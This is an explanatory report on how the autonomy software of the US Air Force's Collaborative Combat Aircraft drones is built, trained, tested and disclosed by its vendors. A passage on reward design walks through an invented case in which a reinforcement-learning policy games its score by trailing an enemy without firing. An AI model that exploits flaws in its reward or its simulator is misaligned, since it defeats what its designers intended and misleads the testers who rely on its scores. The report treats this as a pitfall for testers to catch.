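# Testing the autonomy of uncrewed military aircraft before fielding: how it is built, how it is evaluated and what independent tests can show

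## The aircraft, the software that flies it and the stages of testing

A Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) is an uncrewed jet that the US Air Force is buying to fly beside its crewed fighters. The first two types are the YFQ-42A, from General Atomics, and the YFQ-44A, from Anduril. The Y marks a prototype, and the production versions are the FQ-42 and FQ-44. Their main job will be air-to-air combat (Trevithick 2026, *YFQ-44A Fury ‘Fighter Drone’ Has Fired Its First AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*), though the Air Force also wants them to extend the sensor reach of the fighters they accompany. Their price is secret, but Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the Air Force's fighter purchasing, says the programme is meeting its goal of keeping each aircraft to about a third of the cost of an F-35, or under roughly $30 million, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General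 Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*.

Most armed drones have a human pilot. A crew on the ground flies the MQ-9 Reaper, the best-known American type, through a satellite link. This requires trained people for every aircraft in the air, and an enemy can jam the link. A fighter pilot also can't steer a second aircraft while flying their own. A CCA therefore has to fly itself, while a human gives it tasks, monitors it and decides on the use of weapons.

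How much an uncrewed aircraft does for itself can vary from one flight to the next. When the YFQ-44A first flew, Anduril said there was "no operator with a stick and throttle flying the aircraft behind the scenes", although someone monitored the jet and could order actions at the push of a button. General Atomics had flown the YFQ-42A for the first time two months earlier, using a ground control station to reduce early risk, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril’s CCA Makes First Flight; YFQ-44A Flies Semi-Autonomously*. Both aircraft are CCAs and both flights succeeded, but only Anduril's provides much evidence about software flying without a pilot. Readers of a test announcement therefore need to know whether a person or software was flying the aircraft.

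### One order, from the cockpit to the control surfaces

In a test that General Atomics announced in February 2026, an F-22 pilot told the company's MQ-20 Avenger drone to adjust its waypoints and fly combat air patrols, according to The Aviationist's *F-22 Raptor Again Controls MQ-20 Avenger In New Autonomy Test* (2026). The MQ-20 is an older drone and was a stand-in for newer uncrewed aircraft.

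In an earlier October 2025 flight with the same two types, the F-22 pilot used a tablet to give the drone orders, and radios and a data link from L3Harris connected the two aircraft. General Atomics' own mission autonomy software flew the drone, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-22 Pilot Controls ‘CCA Surrogate’ Drone from Cockpit* reported.

Mission autonomy is the software that interprets a task and chooses tactics. Given the task "patrol this area", it has to work out the shape of the circuit, the height and speed, where to point the sensors, what to do about an unknown aircraft, and when to return for fuel. It then passes down much narrower instructions, typically a path to follow, or a heading, height and speed to hold.

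Flight autonomy then takes over. This software keeps the aircraft stable and makes it take off, follow a path and land. If the path bends left, the software works out how steeply to bank and how much thrust to add, then sends commands to the actuators, the motors that move the control surfaces (the hinged parts of the wings and tail). As the aircraft rolls, its sensors measure the roll and the software corrects the error, many times a second. Helfrich describes this layer as "the basic things that make sure that the aircraft flies and it's safe", in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CCA’s AI Pilots Step into the Spotlight*. For take-off too, a human gives the instruction and the mission autonomy makes the flight software carry it out.

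Separating mission autonomy from flight autonomy lets the Air Force change the tactics without changing the software that keeps the aircraft in the air, provided that both use a common set of interfaces, the government-owned A-GRA. It also gives testers several places to look when something goes wrong. If the jet strays out of its patrol area, the pilot may have drawn the area badly, the data link may have dropped part of the message, the mission autonomy may have planned the circuit badly, or the flight autonomy may have flown it badly. These faults look much alike from the ground. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that delay, noise or a miscalibrated sensor in one stage can cause larger problems in all the later stages, so it recommends testing each component alone and then again inside the complete system.

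The rule for weapons is different, because the decision to release one stays with a human operator, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. It also quotes General Dale White, who oversees the programme, as saying that a CCA can carry out the firing sequence "autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The two statements are only just compatible, in that a person decides to fire the missile and software carries out the steps between that decision and the launch. In the July 2026 test, Anduril's software took in a target track, an operator told the aircraft to engage, and the aircraft fired.

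The Pentagon's terms for these arrangements are *in the loop* (a human must approve each decision), *on the loop* (a human watches and can step in) and *out of the loop* (no human does either). One aircraft can pass through all three in a single flight. According to the Air Force, a human is in the loop when a CCA fires a missile. A human is probably on the loop while it flies its patrol circuit, but if the data link fails, no human is in or on the loop while the link is down. The Pentagon wants testers to examine the changes between these states as well as the states themselves, including cases where the system relies on a human to intervene and no human does.

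### Autonomy and artificial intelligence

Autonomy and artificial intelligence are different things, though people use the terms interchangeably, which is a mistake in testing. A machine is autonomous when it carries out a task someone has given it without outside control. Artificial intelligence is one way to achieve this. Programmers can also write an autonomous system entirely by hand, as a long list of rules (if fuel is below this level, return to base), and the Department of Defense accepts that an autonomous system may contain no machine learning.

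Its guidebook uses the example of a driverless ground vehicle. A learned component might process the camera video, while hand-written rules and a road database plan the route. Another component combines their outputs and works the brakes and steering. An "AI-enabled vehicle" could therefore have only one learned part in a dozen. It matters which part is learned, because an engineer can read a rule and reason about what it will do in an untested case, but can learn very little from reading the millions of numbers in a trained neural network. The network's performance in untested conditions is therefore largely unknown.

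There are two main ways to produce a learned component for an aircraft.

Supervised learning uses examples labeled with the right answers. Engineers might collect a hundred thousand infrared images and have people label each one as a fighter, airliner, bird or cloud. The network predicts a label for an image, and a training program measures the error and adjusts the network's numbers to reduce it. After enough rounds, the network labels new images well, as long as they resemble the ones it was trained on. This method suits perception, the job of turning sensor signals into a picture of what is out there, because there is usually a right answer that a person can write down.

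Reinforcement learning trains software without examples of correct actions, since nobody can label the correct stick position for every instant of a dogfight. Designers instead build a simulator and a scoring system that awards points for getting behind the opponent and deducts a large number for hitting the ground. The software flies badly at first, but over a very large number of simulated flights, training strengthens the choices that led to higher total scores. The result is a learned policy, a rule for turning observations into actions that no programmer wrote. Engineers use the method for manoeuvre and, more ambitiously, for tactics. The X-62A, a modified F-16 that the Air Force uses as a flying test bed, has flown policies of this kind against a crewed F-16. People make errors in designing both the scoring system and the simulator, and a policy can score extremely well by exploiting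 errors in either.

Much good aircraft software uses neither method. Engineers normally design the innermost loop, which moves the control surfaces, with classical control theory, because its mathematics of stability has been developed over decades. They can also write tactics by hand, as branching rules that choose among predefined manoeuvres.

The Air Force's releases on the CCA's first flight, missile shot and production contracts do not identify any flying, sensing or tactical function as learned. Trade press reports are ambiguous. FlightGlobal wrote that General Atomics spent five years "training" the YFQ-42A's flight software on the MQ-20, which might mean machine learning, or might mean that engineers flew hand-written code and fixed the problems they found. Air & Space Forces Magazine calls the mission autonomy products "AI pilots" that "learn" to fly new aircraft, which is ambiguous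 in the same way. The clearest reference to a learned component is to a large language model that would not fly the aircraft. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the Experimental Operations Unit that works out how to use CCAs, wants the model to explain after a sortie why the autonomy did what it did. Air & Space Forces Magazine described it as still in development.

None of this shows that the CCA's tactics are hand-written. The aircraft may well use learned policies, and the companies may have described some of them elsewhere. The label "AI pilot" is not enough to establish whether a neural network flies the jet.

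### Contractor, developmental and operational testing

Whatever is inside, the software has to get through testing, and American practice recognises three kinds.

| Kind of testing | Who runs it | When | The question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor | The developer, on its own product | From the first components onward | Does it work the way we designed it? |
| Developmental | The government oversees; the contractor often does much of the work | Throughout development | Does it meet the specifications? |
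| Operational | An organisation independent of the developer, with typical users | Usually late, once the system is close to what units will receive | Does it work for its mission, in realistic conditions? |

A system can pass one stage of testing and fail the next. For example, a jet may meet its specification for turning rate and still be useless to a squadron whose pilots can't tell what it is about to do.

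In practice the boundaries between these stages are blurry, especially the one between the contractor's tests and the government's. The government agency plans and monitors developmental testing, but the contractor normally conducts it, according to *Development Test and Evaluation* on AcqNotes, a reference site on defence buying. The CCA follows this pattern. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Collaborative Combat Aircraft, YFQ-42A takes to the air for flight testing* (2025), the vendors are in charge of developmental testing. The 412th Test Wing, at Edwards Air Force Base in California, makes a separate evaluation, and the Experimental Operations Unit, at Nellis in Nevada, assesses the aircraft from an operator's point of view. An official who announces progress in "developmental testing" may therefore be describing tests run by a vendor such as Anduril.

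The Nellis unit's work is harder to classify. In an exercise at Edwards, the unit's own airmen generated and flew every YFQ-44A sortie, with "a warfighter, not an engineer or test pilot" at the controls, as Jensen said in the U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. Having ordinary users operate the aircraft is one part of operational testing. But the unit's task is to invent tactics for the CCA and help get it into service, not to judge whether it is good enough, and Air & Space Forces Magazine described the activity as experimenting rather than testing. Formal operational testing has its own Pentagon instruction and its own office. Helfrich defends the early exercise by arguing that "an 85% solution in the hands of a warfighter today" beats a perfect one that never arrives. That is reasonable if somebody knows what is in the missing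 15%, and finding that out is a large part of the purpose of operational testing.

Pentagon guidance is moving away from separate stages of testing that run in sequence and each end in a decision. The Department of Defense wants the stages to overlap and share data, starting in early research and continuing after the system enters service, because software can change faster than it is tested. If a vendor ships an update every week, a year-long test produces results for an outdated version. The department acknowledges a tradeoff here between the speed and quality of testing. Sharing data also limits independence, because when all the testers rely on the same flights, an evaluation is independent only to the extent that the evaluators helped decide what to test on those flights.

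### From two prototypes to a production order

The CCA programme has moved fast enough to make this a practical worry. In April 2024 the Air Force chose General Atomics and Anduril from five bidders to continue designing, building and testing their aircraft. The YFQ-42A first flew on 27 August 2025 and the YFQ-44A on 31 October.

The mission autonomy software was added later and came from other companies. The Air Force had paired Collins Aerospace, part of RTX, with General Atomics, and the software firm Shield AI with Anduril. Collins's Sidekick flew the YFQ-42A in February 2026. By 25 February Shield AI's Hivemind had flown the YFQ-44A, and during that flight the aircraft switched to Anduril's own Lattice. Jensen compared the early flights to a student pilot's, in that they tested whether the aircraft could stay in its airspace and avoid other aircraft.

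In April a YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in California. Test flights of the type stopped for about six weeks and resumed in May with a software fix. On 17 June 2026 the Air Force awarded both companies production contracts for at least 150 aircraft in total by the end of the decade. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Helfrich said the crash had not been a factor in choosing two builders.

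Testing continued after the order. In July the YFQ-44A fired its first missile, against a digital target. In October an F-22 pilot controlled an FQ-44 from the cockpit for the first time (Trevithick, 2026, *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit*), and by early December the YFQ-42 had launched a missile from its internal bay (Singsit, 2026, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*). By September the Air Force had also expanded its plans and wanted at least 500 CCAs by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*).

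The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* names six firms in the pool competing to supply the software: Anduril, General Atomics, Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, RTX Collins and Shield AI. Three of them, Anduril, RTX Collins and Shield AI, have money now to develop the first operational software. Press reports of the June awards gave different counts. The summary line above Novelly (2026), *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*, referred to "six other companies", while Aviation Week's *USAF Awards CCA Production Contracts To Anduril, General Atomics* referred to "three other firms". The word "other" is wrong in both reports, because the six include both aircraft builders, Anduril and General Atomics, and the three include Anduril.

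Those three have six months to develop their software as far as they can. The Air Force will then keep one or two of them for another six months. It will name a primary provider by summer 2027, and the software must be good enough for first operational use by then. Those not chosen stay in the pool, and the Air Force can buy licences from any member of the pool for six years. The price depends partly on what operators think of the product.

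The Air Force ordered the airframes about a year before it was due to choose their mission autonomy software. It separated the two deliberately, under the slogan "software sold separately". This keeps the vendors competing and lets a better product replace a worse one without a new aircraft. The Air Force said that the FQ-42 and FQ-44 met its mission requirements and were ready for full-scale manufacturing. By the time of the June decision, it had evidence about the two airframes, their flight autonomy and some early mission software. It could not have had test results for the finished combination of aircraft and mission autonomy, because the mission autonomy was still unfinished.

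## How contractors collect data, train, evaluate and deploy

Developers of mission autonomy work in a loop. They record flights, use the recordings to build a simulator, train or write software in it, score the result, run it on the real flight computer and fly it. Then they repeat the process with the new recordings and release an update. None of the three companies now developing the CCA's first operational software has published its whole loop. But the steps are fairly standard engineering, and two research groups that trained simulated aircraft have described some of them in enough detail to show where those steps go wrong.

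### Recording and labelling flights

Recorders on a test aircraft store its position, speed, attitude (where the nose points and how far the wings are banked), control-surface movements and sensor output. If a pilot is flying, they also store the stick and throttle movements. Every measurement needs an accurate time stamp. At 250 metres per second, a clock error of a fifth of a second puts the aircraft 50 metres from where it was, and a network trained on the recording will learn that error.

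Even expert pilots produce imperfect data. *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning* (Cilan, Demir and colleagues, 2026) describes how test pilots flew aerobatics in a simulator for Turkish Aerospace. Their time was expensive, so the engineers worked from one recording per manoeuvre, and most of the recordings contained some noise. The team therefore also drew clean versions by hand. In the hand-drawn loop, for instance, the aircraft starts with its wings level, and then its climb angle rises steadily to 90 degrees. Such synthetic data is clean and cheap, but it contains only what the engineers already knew.

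People have to label the recordings used to train perception. A distant aircraft may cover a dozen pixels, and one person will label it a fighter and another a business jet. Recordings of some targets are also scarce. An American contractor is unlikely to have many infrared recordings of a Chinese J-20 fighter flying straight at the camera. It can render artificial images from a 3-D model, but the network may then learn to recognise the unnaturally clean edges of the rendered aircraft and miss the real one.

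According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components, partly because a model's output depends on its training data in complex ways. The guidebook therefore covers how to test the datasets as well as the finished software.

### Dividing the data

Engineers divide labelled data into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the network and the validation set to compare versions and decide when to stop training. They should use the test set only once, at the end, to estimate how well the chosen version will perform on new data.

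Training, validation and test images should come from separate flights. Suppose a camera took 100,000 infrared images over fifty flights. If engineers shuffle the images and set aside 15% for testing, nearly every test image will closely resemble a training image taken a fraction of a second earlier against the same cloud. The network will score very well on the test but may do much worse on a new flight. Dividing the images by flight, with perhaps 35 flights for training, seven for validation and eight for testing, gives a more realistic score. It also makes clear that the test sample is small, since it covers only eight flights however many images they produced.

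Repeated use also makes a test set less reliable. Suppose a team builds twenty versions of a network, each of which would get 90% of new images right, and scores them all on the same 1,000 images. If the versions make their errors independently, the best of them will score nearly 92% by luck alone. A team that reports that score overstates the network's accuracy, even if nobody cheated. This is one reason a government may withhold some test data from the developer.

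Because a learned policy has no labelled examples to split into training and test sets, engineers have to split the scenarios and test the policy from starting conditions not used in training. Cilan and colleagues started most of their training flights at 4,000 feet. Policies trained that way could still fly a normal loop from other heights, because a loop takes the aircraft through a wide range of heights. The lateral loop stays at roughly one height, and changing the starting height disrupted it significantly unless training had included several starting heights. Tests that all started at 4,000 feet would not have revealed this problem.

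### The simulator and the reward

Before reinforcement learning can start, someone has to write the simulator's equations for the aircraft, sensors, weapons and opponent, and decide what to leave out. In *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the Swiss group of Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues (2025) based its simulated aircraft on the French Rafale fighter but left out a lot, holding every aircraft at one altitude and giving each one perfect information. The cannon covers a cone in front of the nose, and one of the two aircraft types has an 85% chance of destroying an opponent inside that cone and within 4.5 kilometres.

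These choices are reasonable for exploring tactics with few resources, which was the group's aim. But a policy trained in that simulation has never traded height for speed, which is a large part of real air combat. Judging how much such gaps matter requires evidence about simulation itself.

Inside the simulator, training searches for the policy that earns the highest expected discounted sum of rewards:

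J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

Here π is the policy and r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive moments. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With one-second steps and γ = 0.99, a point earned a minute from now counts for about 0.55 of a point earned now. E is the average over many simulated fights, since opponents and luck vary from one fight to the next. The formula reflects what the designers wanted only through the rewards, so if the rewards describe it badly, successful training produces the wrong behaviour.

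In an invented example, a designer wants the aircraft to get behind an opponent and shoot it down. Getting behind is the hard part, so the designer awards 1 point for each second the opponent is inside the cannon's cone. A kill earns 50 points and ends the fight, and fights last at most five minutes.

A policy that reaches the firing position, shoots at once and hits earns 50 points. A policy that reaches the same position and stays there without firing earns 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² and so on for 300 seconds, which comes to about 95. So training favours an aircraft that follows an armed enemy for five minutes without firing, using up fuel and giving enemy reinforcements time to arrive. (If the policy can observe the clock, it can earn about 97 by shooting in the last second.) The training graph would still look excellent, because the average score climbs towards 95. Engineers would catch the problem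 only by measuring something outside the reward, such as the number of kills or the time each one took.

Raising the reward for a kill to 200 fixes this, because shooting at once is then the best choice. Suppose the designer also deducts 50 points when the aircraft is shot down, and that leaving the fight scores zero. Ignoring the points for position, a fight with a probability p of winning is worth 200p − 50(1 − p), which is above zero whenever p is more than one in five. The policy will therefore enter fights that it loses almost four times out of five. A commander might sometimes accept those odds for a cheap uncrewed jet, but the commander should make that decision, and here the designer made it by setting the point values.

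Published work contains milder cases. Cilan and colleagues rewarded their simulated aircraft for staying close to the target roll angle, climb angle, heading and speed. They also penalized large jumps between consecutive control commands, because these make an aircraft oscillate and vibrate. They call reward design one of the challenging parts of the method, because a single number at each step has to describe the whole task. The Department of Defense's guidebook isn't much help yet, as the department has left a fuller discussion of reinforcement learning to later releases.

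### Self-play

The policy also needs an opponent to train against. Engineers can write one by hand, but the policy will soon learn to exploit that opponent's weaknesses and will be able to beat few others. In self-play, the opponent is a copy of the policy, so it improves as the policy does.

In self-play, a policy that trains only against its latest copy can cycle through strategies without improving overall. Suppose that tight turning beats fast passes, fast passes beat long-range shooting, and long-range shooting beats tight turning. The policy may keep switching to whichever style beats its latest copy, eventually returning to the one it started with. The usual remedy is a league, in which the policy also fights a selection of its older versions and so has to remain able to beat them.

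Selmonaj and colleagues combined league play with a curriculum, a series of training scenarios of increasing difficulty. They trained separate policies for fighting and for escaping, one pair for each of the two aircraft types. Then they trained a "commander" policy that chooses between them as the fight develops. This division lets a tester check whether the commander chose to fight when it should have fled, or chose correctly but the policy it chose flew badly.

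Even in a league, the policy gets no practice against a manoeuvre that no member tries, and all the members come from the same training process in the same simulator. Winning 90% of fights inside the league is therefore weak evidence of how the policy would perform against a human pilot or another company's software.

### From a score to a flight

Before anything flies, engineers run the software through a fixed set of scenarios and count how many it passes. The result depends heavily on which scenarios they chose and where they set the pass mark, and a team that sets the mark after looking at the results can pass almost any software. An overall score can also hide a pattern in the failures. If software passes 980 scenarios out of 1,000, the 20 failures might be unrelated, or they might be every scenario in which the data link failed during a turn.

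The next step is hardware-in-the-loop testing, in which engineers connect the real flight computer to the simulator on the ground. The simulator sends the computer artificial sensor signals, and the computer returns commands as if it were flying. This mostly finds timing and wiring faults. For example, a policy may take 10 milliseconds to make a decision on a workstation but 60 on a hot flight computer that is also processing radar data. If the aircraft needs a new command every 50 milliseconds, it will sometimes act on an old one. Because the sensor signals are still artificial, any errors in the simulator carry over into the test.

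Some faults go undetected until flight. In March 2026, Air & Space Forces Magazine wrote that the mission autonomy companies could update their products without worrying about the aircraft's safety because the underlying flight software was already settled. In April, a YFQ-42A crashed. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026) reports that the company's president, David Alexander, traced the crash to a glitch in a newly designed, high-performance autopilot, which is part of that flight software.

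Anduril used its software to fly the YFQ-44A from the first flight. It said beforehand that this would let it "leapfrog" parts of the testing process (Losey, 2025, *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy*). Using the software from the start produces evidence about it earlier, but also makes early faults harder to diagnose because the aircraft and the software are both new.

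### Logs, updates and regression testing

After a flight, engineers study the logs, turn surprising moments into new scenarios and change the software. They look hardest at flights where something visibly went wrong, so if the aircraft passed too close to another and nobody noticed, that event is unlikely to become a scenario.

Every change needs regression testing, which means rerunning old tests to check whether the update broke something that used to work. Suppose the old version passed 950 of 1,000 scenarios and the new one passes 960. The update might have repaired ten failures, or it might have repaired 40 and introduced 30 new ones. If the new failures involve flying near crewed aircraft, the update is worse. Testers have to compare the results scenario by scenario to distinguish these cases.

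With hand-written rules, an engineer can often trace which functions a change affects and concentrate testing on those. Retraining a neural network can alter any of its millions of parameters, so a team that retrains one to recognise an additional type of aircraft cannot safely assume that any of its behaviour is unchanged. The Department of Defense warns that rapid configuration changes make it harder to generalise from particular tests, and so weaken a programme's existing results.

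The CCA programme intends to change its software quickly. Helfrich called the first version a "minimum viable product", the technology industry's term for the simplest version worth using, and said that his team was preparing to work with operators "every single day". Shield AI can already deliver updates quickly. It distributes its software in containers, packages that hold a program and everything it needs to run. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, an aircraft can securely download a new container from the cloud once Shield AI has notified it that one is ready. Delivery is therefore unlikely to delay updates, and the time an update takes will depend mainly on how much of the earlier testing the company repeats.

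### What an outside tester would have to ask for

The developer holds nearly all the evidence about these steps. An outside tester who wanted to check them as well as fly the finished aircraft would need roughly the following.

| Step | Records to request |
|---|---|
| Recording and labelling | Dates, places, weather and sensor versions for each flight; labelling instructions; how often labellers disagreed; the share of synthetic data |
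| Dividing the data | Which flights went into which set; how many times the team used the test set |
| Building the simulator | Its version; a list of what it leaves out; comparisons with real flights |
| Training | The full reward formula and its earlier versions; starting conditions; the opponents; all training runs, including discarded ones |
| Scoring on scenarios | Every scenario and result; the pass mark and the date on which the team set it |
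| Running on the flight computer | Exact hardware and software versions; response times, especially the slowest |
| Flying | Test cards; raw logs; every human intervention; flights that the team cut short or cancelled |
| Updating | What changed and why; results for the old and new versions, scenario by scenario |

### What the companies publish

Shield AI has published the most. In a blog post, Shield AI (2023) said it tests its algorithms with detailed simulation and data from past flights. Shield AI's *Hivemind Enterprise* describes the current products. EdgeOS and Pilot are the parts that engineers adapt for a particular aircraft. Pilot is a catalogue of ready-made behaviours, including object tracking, route planning and teamwork between aircraft. Forge provides tools for designing, testing and analysing the software, and Commander connects the software to an operator's control system.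 *Shield AI - Hivemind Forge*, a portfolio page by the product's lead designer, says Forge contains a scenario designer, a mission planner, a real-time simulator and a test suite.

For post-flight review, Shield AI bought a tool that the software company Crowdbotics had developed to help fighter pilots analyse their own performance. A company executive told Janes that Shield AI had been planning to build something similar for its AI agents when the chance to buy one came up.

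Shield AI has tools for most of the loop from data collection to deployment, but its documents don't show how it uses them. The catalogue doesn't identify which behaviours are learned, and the documents don't give the number of scenarios in the scenario designer.

Shield AI's *Hivemind Completes First CCA Flight Test* (2026) announced that the software had completed "all test points required" on the YFQ-44A, including changes to the mission in flight and "initial operational behaviours". Bradley (2026), a retired F-16 pilot who now works for Shield AI, wrote in *Beyond the Airframe* that it had met every test objective and demonstrated "full mission autonomy". Neither text lists the test points, gives their number or explains what would have counted as failing one. If the points were mostly the student-pilot basics that Jensen described, meeting them all is a good but fairly modest result.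 Bradley also wrote that Hivemind had run on more than 20 platforms, which is decent evidence that Shield AI can connect its software to different aircraft but much weaker evidence about the software's tactics.

Collins has published less about Sidekick. Its February flight on the YFQ-42A included four hours of autonomous operation, managed by a human on the ground, according to Airforce Technology. General Atomics, which builds the aircraft, called the integration seamless in *GA-ASI Achieves New Milestone With Semi-Autonomous CCA Flight* (2026). A Collins spokesperson told Air & Space Forces Magazine that Sidekick had flown on "three or four" platforms during its classified development. The classification partly explains why Collins has published so little, but it also leaves readers unable to tell how thoroughly Sidekick was tested.

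Anduril describes Lattice mainly through what its aircraft have done, especially the YFQ-44A's first flight. Jason Levin, a senior engineering executive at the company, told a conference that Air Force staff work alongside its engineers at its Southern California site, according to Aerospace America's *Anduril Industries Talks Autonomy, Fury's History-Making Flight and What Comes Next*. This may be the most useful detail in any of the three accounts, because staff on site can see failures that the company does not publicize.

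None of the companies gives a failure rate, a number of test scenarios or a pass mark in these accounts. They may well give all three to the Air Force, and they have sensible reasons, including secrecy and competition, not to publish them. But from the public accounts alone, a reader can conclude little more than that the software flew and that the company was satisfied with it.

### Anduril's reported failures and its reply

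In late November 2025, Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reported some of what was missing from Anduril's account. It said that an aircraft had released one of the company's Altius drones over Eglin Air Force Base in Florida that month, and that the drone had fallen 8,000 feet to the ground. A second Altius spiralled down in a separate test. Reuters cited an Air Force test summary for both crashes. It also reported that Anduril had sent about 40 of its helicopter-like Ghost drones to Ukraine early in the war. They struggled against Russian jamming, and a person with direct knowledge said that the company had misjudged how terrain and the jamming of satellite navigation would affect flight plans.

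The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) reported a failure of Lattice itself, though at sea. During a US Navy attempt to launch 30 drone boats running Lattice in May 2025, boats rejected their inputs and stopped in the water. According to an excerpt reprinted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, four sailors warned in a follow-up report of "extreme risk to force and potential for loss of life" unless someone corrected the configuration at once. They also accused Anduril of misguiding the military. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

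The Journal also reported that Ukraine's forces had stopped using Altius because it was vulnerable to jamming, according to Keegan's *WSJ: Anduril's weapons systems have failed during several tests*. But Britain's defence ministry told Reuters that the Ukrainian navy had recently received Altius drones and was satisfied with them. Both accounts could be true, since different units may have used different versions.

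Anduril told the Journal that it works by "moving fast, testing constantly, failing often, refining our work", and that this makes it easier to criticize. Chomsky quotes the company's longer reply in *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. The company said that more than 200 engineers at six sites run thousands of tests a year, and that the press had picked out a handful. When a software fault made an Altius launch tube recoil dangerously, engineers paused the demonstration, fixed the fault and flew the drone two days later. The company acknowledged that Altius and Ghost had struggled early in Ukraine. It said it redesigned Ghost with Ukrainian feedback, and that the resulting Ghost X later met new standards there and in US government tests of resistance to jamming.

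This is a good argument when applied to development tests. A company that never crashes a prototype is probably testing too gently, and crashing a small drone on a range is a cheap way to find a fault. Shield AI's experience in Ukraine also supports the argument, since its V-BAT drone passed demanding Ukrainian jamming tests after eight months of changes in 2024, according to Fortune (2025).

The argument is much weaker for a product that the company has already called ready. Anduril has described Altius as battle-ready and says it has sent hundreds to Ukraine since 2022. Ukrainian soldiers were using the Ghost drones that failed against jamming, and the Navy's boats were in an exercise near other vessels. In such settings, people other than the developer bear the risk of a failure. *Anduril CEO* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that in December Anduril's chief executive, Brian Schimpf, blamed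 established contractors for the bad press and said that they would "fight dirty". He may be right about the contractors, but their motives don't affect whether the drones crashed.

None of these failures involved the YFQ-44A, a much larger and more expensive aircraft. A fault in a boat's configuration may be unrelated to the version of Lattice that flies a jet. The failures are evidence more about how the company works than about the CCA.

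The two crashes also can't be turned into a failure rate. An Anduril spokesperson told Reuters that the incidents were isolated examples among hundreds of tests and that Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, but did not give the results of those flights. Two crashes in 200 comparable flights would be 1%, and two in 2,000 would be 0.1%. Reuters tried to find out how many Altius test flights had failed but could not, so there may have been more crashes than the two it documented that month.

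## What open-standard mission systems add to testing

If one company makes an aircraft and all its software, outsiders have to ask that company what passes between the parts. The A-GRA puts a government-owned interface between them, so testers can record the messages that cross it and compare two companies' programs on the same aircraft. Both are much harder when each manufacturer has a private interface. But software can follow every rule of an interface and still choose terrible tactics, so it matters what the rules cover.

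### What the standards fix

An interface standard fixes the messages that components exchange. For example, it might define a patrol order as the corners of an area, a height range in metres and an end time. It can also fix the sequence of an exchange (an order, an acceptance or refusal, then progress reports), how quickly a component must answer, and which components may give orders to which. The vendor decides how the software turns the order into a route.

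The Universal Command and Control Interface (UCI) is the Air Force's common vocabulary for orders and reports. Version 2.5, released in January 2026, defines the messages, the patterns for exchanging them and the compliance requirements, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Universal Command and Control (C2) Interface (UCI) Standard* (2026). It doesn't prescribe hardware, an operating system, an encoding or a way of transmitting the messages, and each programme adopts only the messages it needs. Two aircraft that use UCI may therefore be unable to communicate until engineers agree on which messages to use and how to encode and send them. Those choices also affect delay. Military Embedded Systems' *From concept to capability to compliance* warns that the software layers that make parts interchangeable add overhead, and that delay matters in autonomous flight control.

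Open Mission Systems (OMS) applies the same idea to the sensors and software inside an aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Open Mission Systems (OMS) in a Nutshell* gives the example of adding a target recognition program to an aircraft that has a radar, a video camera and an infrared search sensor. Engineers recompile the program with a standard software layer, and the program then receives the sensors' output and sends back the objects it has identified. They also have to adjust the operator's display and the service that monitors the system's health, but not the sensors or the vehicle management system, which controls the aircraft. This is the main attraction for testers, because parts that haven't changed should need less retesting.

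The Air Force says that OMS guarantees only "Plug and Talk", not "plug and play", and that engineers still have to make the components work together. Vendors must disclose a component's external interfaces and the resources it needs, but not its inner workings. An aircraft can also comply in part, so a tester can't tell from the label "OMS-compliant" how much of the aircraft the standard covers.

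OMS has since become part of a wider standard for aircraft sensors and computing, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Agile Mission Suite Government Reference Architecture (AMS GRA)*. The A-GRA is the counterpart for autonomy. Architectures for both purposes use UCI, according to the Air Force's *Universal Command & Control Interface (UCI)*. The A-GRA has existed since at least 2024, and the Air Force announced its public release on 28 July 2026.

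The U.S. Air Force's *Air Dominance Architectures* (2025) assigns the flight autonomy and an A-GRA-compliant vehicle to the aircraft's manufacturer. A mission autonomy company builds compliant software, which the manufacturer integrates into the vehicle. This is slightly awkward for the CCA, because both manufacturers also sell mission autonomy. Anduril, for example, has to integrate software from Shield AI, a competitor, into the YFQ-44A. There is no sign that Anduril has done this badly, but before comparing scores, a government tester should check that both companies' software got similar engineering help.

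### One patrol order, message by message

The A-GRA covers the path between the command and control system and the vehicle management system, with mission autonomy in the middle. An order therefore crosses two boundaries. The example below is invented, and real messages contain much more.

A standard can define every step in giving an order to a CCA, up to its acceptance. For example, a fighter pilot draws a patrol area on a tablet, and the control software sends the CCA a message with an order number, the four corners of the area, a height range of 6,000 to 8,000 metres and an end time of 14:30. The mission autonomy checks that the message is complete and that the sender is authorised to give the order, then replies that it accepts.

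The mission autonomy then plans the patrol, a step that has little to do with the standard. At the second boundary, the mission autonomy sends a list of route points to the flight autonomy, which checks whether the aircraft can make the turns and accepts or rejects the route. While the aircraft flies, the flight autonomy sends back the aircraft's position, speed and fuel. The mission autonomy uses this data to report to the pilot that the patrol is under way.

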